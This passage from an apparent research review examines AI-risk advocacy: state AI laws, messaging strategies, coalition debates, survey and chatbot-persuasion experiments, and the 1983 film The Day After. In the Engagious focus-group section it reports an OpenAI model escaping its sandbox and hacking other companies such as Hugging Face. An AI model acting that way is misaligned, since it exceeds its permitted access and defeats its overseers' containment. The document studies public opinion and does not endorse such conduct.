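More recent state laws are also evidence that warnings of extinction haven't greatly crowded out other AI harms in American legislatures. According to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, states enacted 144 AI laws that year, up from 99 in 2024, and 67 of the 144 restricted deepfakes. The best-known safety laws, in California and New York, require developers of the most advanced models to prepare and share safety reports. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on employment made up 9.6%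 of the total, more than those on AI safety (5.4%) and frontier models (2.9%) combined. Because the number of AI laws grew, a law on one harm also didn't have to replace a law on another.

The *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, found that states had moved away from rules on algorithmic discrimination, the problem Buolamwini is best known for. But they moved mainly towards transparency, consumer protection and rules for companion chatbots, so if anything displaced discrimination, it was probably other present-day concerns.

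### Could other harms crowd out extinction?

People who worry about extinction often suspect the opposite effect, that attention to bias and job losses crowds out extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, but their article gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. A commenter on the LessWrong post rightly points out that the result need not hold in reverse. People already thought present harms were likely, so a few headlines about extinction may not have changed their minds. They thought catastrophe was less likely, and might find it easier to dismiss.

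If bad news about AI makes people warier of AI in general, it shouldn't matter much which harm they read about first, so the result should be the same in both directions. This would fit the pandemic studies, which mostly found that worrying more about one problem didn't make people worry less about others.

Competition between solutions could be a bigger problem for advocates than competition for people's concern. The same LessWrong commenter argues that halting AI development would also limit many present harms, but fixing a biased or racist system wouldn't prevent humans from losing control of AI. A legislator who has voted to ban deepfakes may feel he has dealt with AI, even if he is as worried about extinction as before.

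*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims that something like this has happened in Washington, where concerns about AI ethics have made politicians hostile to the word "safety" and less willing to hear about extinction, though this is only its author's impression. Narayanan, in the same post, thinks the two camps have benefited from each other since Biden's order, although they rarely want to work together. A better test would be to compare how individual legislators vote on both kinds of bill. If one concern crowds out the other, legislators who support one kind of bill should become less likely to support the other.

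## What have advocates proposed for winning and keeping attention?

Advocates who think AI risk gets too little attention disagree about why, so they propose different remedies. Those who blame the short life of news stories want to supply more stories. Those who think extinction is too remote for most people to care about would rather talk about jobs and children. A few doubt that public attention is worth having and prefer to persuade ministers and officials.

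### More stories, and famous people to tell them

Soon after the pause letter of March 2023, one advocate urged others to keep AI risk in the news by accepting nearly every interview, refusing only reporters who had already treated the subject as a joke. Stories fade quickly, so advocates would have to keep offering new ones. The advocate's model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-city mayor who went on almost any programme that would have him during the 2020 Democratic primary and later became US transportation secretary. The advocate also counted on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have heard it before.

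Buttigieg is a favourable example, because a candidate gains when voters recognise his name, while a warning works only if people remember what it was about. The advocate expected newcomers to remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everyone, but thought this was the important part anyway. The advocate also guessed that fewer than a quarter of news items would be hostile and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react badly to the rest. Together, these guesses allow for hostile coverage or a bad reaction in up to 44% of encounters (¼ + ¾ × ¼).

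Other people in AI safety replied that they would rather be accurate than widely quoted. They argued that interviewers press guests to take sides, which may lead guests to say things they don't believe. They also worried that a government might hear only that AI is powerful, not that it is dangerous, and join the race to build it. The advocate answered that AI was already all over the news, so more coverage could hardly make it sound more powerful. That was a fair answer a few months after ChatGPT's release, and it is stronger now.

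The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, now supplies news without going through reporters. In May 2026 its staff launched AI StopWatch, which publishes two to five items every day and a daily digest that also comes out as a podcast. Mitch Howe, who works on it, worries less about a shortage of AI news than about its inconsistency. On the same day, one article may describe AI as a threat to every job and another as a scam.

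Howe and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items over six months and had Claude list up to four assumptions behind each. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, items that treated AI as an extinction risk became a little more common, but items that called such fears dangerous, or a way to inflate company valuations, soon far outnumbered them. This is weak evidence, because Howe calls his method crude and Claude both identified the assumptions and grouped them, but it suggests that advocates can't rely on an event alone to make their case.

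People have to subscribe to StopWatch, so it is better suited to keeping attention than to winning it. MIRI (2024) expected to need to do both, and its communications strategy combines quick reactions to the news with books and websites that stay useful for years. Someone might see a clip on social media, look up the book, and then sign up for a newsletter to keep following the subject.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that places articles about AI risk in the press, puts more weight on major news events. An open letter or a Nobel Prize gives editors a dated event and a famous person to feature, which AI risk usually lacks. The Observatory's founder wants the largest outlets to feature Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as often and for as long as possible. But editors can easily find an equally eminent scientist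 who disagrees, such as LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. The founder's answer is to recruit more academics, and the survey of 2,700 researchers suggests that there are many to approach.

Such moments also pass quickly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023, but the British summit that November had little effect, and search numbers stayed very low throughout. This is a rough measure, since someone who has just heard Hinton on the radio may not search for those two words.

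### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is the wrong subject for advocates to raise, no matter who delivers the message. They argue that advocates need public pressure because AI is a low priority for the public, which leaves policy to officials and well-funded lobbyists. Three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement.

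They offer three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast of AI systems rapidly improving themselves feel unrealistic. And people remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers borrowed these ideas from work on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that the ideas explain reactions to AI.

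*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because they list it among the films that mobilised the public, yet its subject was mass death. They answer that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it weakens their first reason, because it implies that people can face a message about death if the danger is familiar.

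The search data show much more interest in individual deaths. Searches for "AI suicide" rose with news coverage of the suicides of a Belgian man in 2023 and two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of Raine's death. His story probably made people think about regulation, though people can search for a topic without going on to do anything about it.

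In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, so advocates could reach them through their existing grievances.

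Their most direct evidence is a message test from October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores around zero.

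Jobs scored highest and children also did well, while existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance is unlikely to explain the order of the messages. The choice of messages could have affected the theme scores more, because three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

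Because respondents had to choose between messages, the test also measured only relative preference. Jobs could have come first and extinction last whether respondents found all 18 messages gripping or dull. Nor did the test measure whether anyone later signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a problem for a theme meant to get people to act.

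The researchers also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. They sorted the five-country sample into 20 groups based on answers to 15 questions, each a choice between opposing statements, and they recommend two groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI a lot and are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, and worry more about society than about their own work. Both groups are unusually active in politics, but a warning about job loss suits the first much better than the second.

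All this helps with AI risk only if laws against everyday harms also reduce the chance of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think they could. A law prompted by teenage suicides might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They also admit that lawmakers might stop at an age limit for chatbots, which would calm the public without reducing the chance of catastrophe.

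MIRI, by contrast, favours blunt warnings. It wants the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and its staff say publicly that they expect such AI to kill everyone. They defend this bluntness by saying that many other organisations already offer a milder message, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. They also argue that a milder message wouldn't persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as those MIRI wants. They accept that officials may discount what they say or stop inviting them for a while.

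Leahy and Gabe also object on moral grounds to people who want AGI development to stop but campaign for something that sounds more feasible. They argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, and that it also "makes for a terrible strategy". But an advocate can begin with jobs without hiding anything, as long as she believes what she says about jobs and answers honestly when someone asks about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects to opening with extinction and cites a grievance that could come first instead: 84% of Britons worry that their government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety.

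Much of this dispute is about which laws the two sides want. A teenager's death can justify safety tests and audits, but it can't easily justify a worldwide halt, so MIRI could accept every figure that Trippenbach and colleagues report and still reject their advice.

### Allies with other worries

A popular message gives advocates power only if someone organises the people who like it. Transformer's article on "normies", people outside the AI safety community, describes a March 2026 protest at Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, many with signs that only insiders would understand. Advocates can't match the $140 million that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, claims to have raised, so the article argues that they need allies with power over AI companies as customers, workers, investors and voters.

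John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, would look for these allies in an ordinary Ohio family where the father dislikes the new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls such complaints "symptoms" of an underlying problem, which he sees as a small set of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. He thinks people who warn of extinction are describing the same problem from another angle.

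In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects a coalition like this to lose sight of its original purpose. People join a movement for specific demands and may feel betrayed when those change, but useful AI safety policy has to keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths are easy to count. An AI safety movement would have no such count to show that extinction risk had fallen, so its members would drift towards causes they already feel strongly about, such as the environment or opposition to big companies.

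*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related complaint about "hobby politics". It argues that advocates must discuss treaties and limits on computing power, because these are their purpose, but that they lose credibility with people who don't already agree with them if they also take positions on immigration or the Middle East. Jobs and data centres fall in between. They concern AI, but an advocate who joins a campaign against a data centre may have to defend claims about its water use that she thinks are wrong.

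Supporters of a coalition reply that existential risk already comes last on the public's list of worries about AI, so it has little to lose. To limit drift, the campaign group PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions, chiefly a pause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab, who thinks the climate movement's quarrelsome factions stay together because they all want less warming. A pause could be that kind of shared goal for some people, but a screenwriter whose work was used to train a chatbot may only want payment.

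### Persuading the few

The AI safety community has long preferred to persuade powerful people directly. This approach helped produce President Biden's executive order, Britain's AI institute and parts of the EU's AI Act, but it left those gains with few defenders among the public. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

Leicht still thinks a mass movement would do more harm than good. His main example is a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. He credits the vote to opposition that looked spontaneous, from figures such as the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Politicians who hear from 5,000 angry voters assume that many more feel the same. If they learn that a foundation paid to organise those voters, they may ignore them, along with everyone who had complained unprompted.

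Leicht also worries that the public will judge careful experts by the movement's worst moments. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race between them. He said he regretted the words. The man arrested over the attack on Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues instead that a well-organised movement gives angry people something better to do. A single attack isn't enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

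Extreme groups can also help more moderate ones. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked their methods, but home insulation became a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people see the moderates as clearly separate, but he doubts they would in AI safety, where the same funders may support both kinds of group.

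The Senate vote shows that public opinion can matter even to someone who distrusts movements. Leicht mainly objects to manufacturing public opinion, and would rather support narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. Britain's campaigners against the slave trade lobbied Parliament and built popular support at the same time. They took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to get the trade banned, which would be too slow for anyone who expects AGI by 2030.

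### A clock for AI

In response to Yudkowsky's claim that AGI will have no fire alarm, one reader proposed building one modelled on the Doomsday Clock. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used that clock to sum up many details about weapons and diplomacy in a single number. The clock still makes news, most recently in January 2026, when it was set to 85 seconds to midnight, as the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026) reports. The AI version would show the expected date of a single event, which its makers would have to define in one sentence.

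The Swiss business school IMD has built something similar, the *AI Safety Clock*, which started in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which AGI outside human control could do significant harm. IMD tracks how well AI systems reason, how independently they work and how much they can do in the physical world, as well as regulation, which can move the clock back. It draws on more than 1,000 websites, 3,470 news feeds and expert opinion. IMD (2025) moved the clock to 20 minutes after its first year, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 the following March.

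It is hard to say what one minute on this clock means. If it kept moving 11 minutes every 18 months, it would reach midnight around August 2028. IMD says it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, so it would then have to slow the clock or declare midnight even though nothing visible had happened. The *Bulletin* also had few minutes left on its clock and began counting in seconds in 2020.

IMD responds to the charge of alarmism by saying that it wants to raise awareness, not alarm. People seem more likely to be indifferent to its clock than alarmed by it, because a two-minute move, unlike a fire alarm, doesn't call for any particular action that day. The clock does have one advantage over warnings that give a date, because it can't be proved wrong when a date passes.

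### Laws ready for the right moment

Advocates can also draft laws in advance and wait for public attention before pushing them. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed American officials and lobbyists in the late 1970s, found that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when they briefly line up, for example after a disaster or an election. People with a finished proposal can then present it as a solution to whatever problem is getting attention. American supporters of public transport promoted it first as a way to reduce traffic jams, then as a way to reduce air pollution, and then as a response to the energy shortage.

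MIRI proposes that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch" by setting up, in advance, the rules and controls on computing power they would need to halt dangerous AI development. They wouldn't have to agree now that a halt is necessary, but if a frightening event later convinced them, they could act before the public's interest faded.

Prepared laws can go out of date, as Leicht's example of a pause at GPT-4's level shows. Advocates can reduce this risk by drafting laws that let a regulator change the limits. Some preparations are harder because they themselves need public attention. MIRI's off-switch would require an international agreement on computing power, which governments are unlikely to reach while the public isn't paying attention. A surge of attention can also help people with other plans, as Sputnik helped those who wanted a faster arms race.

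### When the danger doesn't arrive

With all these strategies, a loud warning may later look like a false alarm. In 2023 a researcher who shared the concern about extinction suggested that the publicity may have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, people in 2028 would remember 2023 as a panic, and the politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. Advocates would then find it harder to win support just as the danger became real.

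This can happen even to someone who judges the risk perfectly. If an expert correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10%, there is a 90% chance that none will happen, and many people will then conclude that the expert was wrong, as some did about the year-2000 bug.

Other advocates replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody in 2033 would laugh at the warnings. The researcher thought this was a strong counterargument. But impressive systems that do no obvious harm could reassure people and make the warnings look sillier. So far there is no clear sign of a backlash. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people remained concerned about losing control of AI, though another poll suggests that concern about AI's harms has declined.

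The researcher advised saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that some decisions can't wait until somebody does. Such a warning is harder to disprove, but also harder to fit into a headline. Warnings about everyday harms can also be proved wrong, because a forecast of mass unemployment can fail within a few years and anyone can check it. American unemployment was only 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues recommended talking about jobs. Preparing laws in advance carries the least risk of this kind because it doesn't require predicting a date.

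| Strategy | Obstacle it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant supply of news | Stories disappear within days | Careless or misheard warnings |
| Media moments with famous scientists | Few events and few familiar faces | Interest fades, and other eminent scientists disagree |
| Concrete harms instead of extinction | Extinction feels remote | Lawmakers fix only the concrete harm |
| Broad coalition | Advocates have little political power | Allies' causes replace the original one |
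| Standing alarm | No agreed warning sign | People don't know what the number means or what to do about it |
| Laws prepared in advance | Attention fades before anyone can act | The laws go out of date, or no window opens |

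## Which messages change minds when they are tested?

Advocates who disagree about what to say can show people different messages and then survey them. People nearly always report more worry after a warning about AI, but it is harder to tell how much of the change is real, how long it lasts and which warning works best.

### Five hundred Americans and Dutch people

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, starting with the most likely. The question didn't mention AI, and over 90% of respondents left it out of their answers. They typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic.

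The question was part of a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis, which surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each of the ten surveys had 50 participants, who answered the same questions before and after reading or watching one news article or video about AI risk. The study had no control group.

Afterwards, an average of 40% of participants (26% to 64%, depending on the item) named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles, and a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed to do especially well. One commenter thought this was because people saw Hawking as a genius who didn't take political sides. Another credited the writer James Barrat, who speaks well in the video, but we can't tell from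 one clip which explanation is right.

The first set of answers to an open question like this is more informative than the second, because someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will easily think of AI when asked the same question again.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven media items. Before seeing any of them, 12.3% named AI, compared with 6.9% in the first study. ChatGPT had been in the news for months by then, which probably explains much of the rise, but the first sample was partly Dutch, so differences between the countries could explain some of it.

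The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher, compared with about 30% after items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But trust in the outlet can't explain the gap between two articles from *Time*. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, and the other raised it by about 4. His may have been more persuasive, or the gap may be partly chance, since only 50 people saw each item.

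### Three minutes of reading

Wilson used an even simpler design for his 2025 pilot, randomly assigning 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported experts' warnings, and another explained how AI systems pursue goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Twenty readers were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific.

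The 100 readers spent about three minutes on the text on average and then said how it had affected them. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI.

These figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Wilson didn't ask people how concerned they were beforehand, so they had to remember their earlier view and guess how much it had changed. Someone who was already worried might tick "more concerned" just to show agreement with the text. Readers could also tell which answer Wilson wanted, and his friends had an extra reason to give it.

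Asking the same question before and after, as the Observatory did, means people don't have to remember what they thought earlier, but they can still guess the expected answer. Their answers may also change by chance. Suppose nobody learns anything from an article, but a third of readers give a higher percentage the second time, a third give a percentage that is lower by the same amount, and the rest give the same answer. One of the Observatory's measures counted any rise as increased awareness and any fall as no effect, so it would show increased awareness in a third of readers even though the average hadn't changed.

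A control group deals with most of this, because it shows how much answers change without the message. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied chatbot conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its participants already believed a conspiracy theory, and people with unusually strong beliefs often give a more moderate rating the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The researchers therefore had a control group talk to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs, and counted only a fall in belief larger than the control group's as persuasion.

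The effect size of 0.228 that Wilson describes as a "moderate" impact on concern is Cohen's *f*, which measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how far they moved their readers. Those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.179). The story about gradual loss of control ranked first and the text on literal goals ranked last, but a larger test could easily reverse that order.

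*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, where the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The audience was clearly not typical, since it began with a far higher estimate than the Observatory's participants. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. This is encouraging for advocates, though people who already thought catastrophe almost certain could not raise their estimates much.

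### Fear and hope

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read a different article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article, which was entirely about catastrophe, raised people's view of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Still, 91% of the article's readers chose a rating below the top. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also had only a modest effect.

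All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the largest effect, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found it more credible than the frightening one, and were more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening article did best at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Advocates could therefore reasonably choose different articles depending on whether they want a regulator or a pause.

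The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. A stated intention is closer to behaviour than a risk rating is, but people often don't do what they say they will, and the survey didn't measure whether they did.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the results. The evidence that fear itself increases support for a pause is even weaker, because she couldn't randomly assign people to feel afraid. Readers who found the article frightening may already have been inclined to support a pause.

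Two randomised experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, each tested a message meant to increase support for international cooperation on AI. One message asked people whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system, and the other asked them to imagine being president during a crisis with China. Neither made a significant difference, but experiments this small could detect only a very large effect.

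### Jobs, company heads and a break-in

Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about extinction last. A message's subject mattered more than its technique, such as appealing to consensus or telling a story. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a form of misuse, appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality.

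But a compelling message doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Someone may pick the message about jobs because they already believe it. A message about extinction could be picked less often and still change more minds, because fewer people believe it to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to assign each person one message and compare people's views with those of a control group.

Advocates also disagree about who should deliver the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

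For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Catastrophe, which had sounded like conjecture in the first round, now seemed plausible.

But the firm changed other things at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary mentions no control group and gives no figures for the size of the effect, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the break-in. A better test would keep the rest of the script the same and randomly vary one passage, which would feature a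 company head, an independent scientist, a former employee or the break-in.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates can win support for some safety laws without first persuading people that AI might destroy humanity.

### Conversations and facts

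The largest experiments on format concern British political issues rather than AI risk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to chatbots, most of which were trying to persuade them. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

The most effective instruction, to give people facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, a method that draws on people's own experiences, and appeals to moral values both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

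Experiments by Argyle and co-authors (2025) found, by contrast, that neither interaction nor tailoring made AI much more persuasive than a single generic message. The two results can both be right if conversations persuade mainly by conveying more information. A good written message with enough information could then do nearly as well.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, but they also wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

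This suggests advocates should explain more instead of looking for a better slogan. They would have to check the explanation carefully, though, because in the 2025 experiments the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A false claim could do lasting damage to a group that relies mainly on people believing its warnings.

### Outside the survey

People in an experiment read the message because they are paid to. Wilson paid 80 Prolific participants about $1.57 each ($125.71 in total) to read about AI for three minutes. Outside the survey, most of them would probably have scrolled past. Hackenburg's participants chose to keep talking for seven turns on average when two were enough to get paid, so people may enjoy such conversations once they start, but these participants had already agreed to take part.

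Most experiments also leave out opposing arguments. A voter who hears that AI could escape human control may hear the next day that this is hype, or that slowing down would let China win. Johanna's question about a pause did summarise opposing views, and Engagious tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. That script did badly, and listeners didn't believe its promises of miraculous gains in health, food and the economy, but a well-funded opponent would notice this and write a better one.

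Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternatives offered as on the arguments for it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the same ban fell to 38%. A temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. A message that wins support for a ban in a survey may lose it when people can choose a compromise.

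Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (about 15% of the original) after five to ten months, and the effect of talking to a person fell from 7.3 to 0.4 (about 5%). In OpenAI's earlier tests, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), effects were near zero after a week. Those tests measured party preferences, which may return to normal faster because people have held them for years.

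The Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half would persist. Given the newer figures, that looks optimistic for anything longer than a few weeks. Changes in views on AI risk might fade more slowly because people have fewer old opinions to return to, or faster because nothing in daily life reminds them of the danger.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these gaps combine. Suppose a campaign puts each of two videos into a million people's social media feeds. Video A is a detailed explanation, and video B is a funny sketch.

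| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have it in their feed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who watch it | 5% | 20% |
| Viewers (reach) | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of viewers who become concerned (effect) | 10% | 4% |
| Share of that change left after six months | 15% | 15% |
| Extra people concerned after six months | 750 | 1,200 |

The last row multiplies reach, effect and the share that persists, which for video A gives 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 750. Video A would do better in a survey experiment, where everyone has to watch, because it persuades more than twice as many of its viewers as B. But B produces more lasting converts in people's feeds. Applying the survey's 10% to all million people would give 100,000 converts for A, more than a hundred times too many. If opposing messages halved both effects, the totals would be 375 for A and 600 for B.

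If 40% of the effect remained after a month, the number of extra people concerned because of video A would fall to 2,000, so a campaign would do better to show it shortly before a vote than half a year earlier.

An action doesn't fade in the same way. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, but the charity still had the money. Similarly, a message about AI risk could achieve something lasting if it got people to write to their representative right away, even if most of them stopped thinking about AI within a few months.

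## What have awareness campaigns achieved?

A campaign outside the laboratory has to find its own audience. Its organisers can easily count its outputs, such as the number of people who watched or signed something. Its outcomes are the changes it was meant to produce, such as a shift in opinion, a vote or a law, and these are harder to measure because so much else happens at the same time. A large output, such as a petition with a million signatures, may lead to no outcome.

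Campaigns about AI risk are only a few years old, and few people have evaluated them. Researchers have studied campaigns about nuclear war, climate change and health for much longer, and their findings give some idea of what AI risk campaigns might achieve.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. Nearly 39 million households watched it, a record for a television film until 2009, according to Euronews (2023). *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million people and reports that 62% of the households watching television at the time were watching the film.

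American peace groups were then campaigning for a nuclear "freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. They organised viewing parties and vigils around the broadcast. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes in the day before and the day after it. Conservatives also expected the film to influence the public, and one magazine publisher predicted "an ignorant public hysteria".

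The film changed few people's minds about policy. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or the arms build-up. The film did not start a new movement either. Surprisingly, it helped President Reagan, whose nuclear policy the freeze campaigners opposed. His officials may have contributed to this. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed his secretary of state, George Shultz, who told the film's enormous audience that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for American policy.

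Support also had little room to grow, since polls the year before had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze. Overpeck reports that ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer expected or wanted to survive a nuclear war. An advocate would welcome the first two changes but worry about the others, because people who feel powerless may not act on their intentions.

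Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the weeks of public argument about the film contributed to its impact. This could also explain why the researchers who telephoned on the night found so little change, since the people they interviewed before the broadcast had already heard the argument. However, a survey that starts two weeks before the broadcast also picks up the effects of other news, including the dispute over new American missiles in West Germany.

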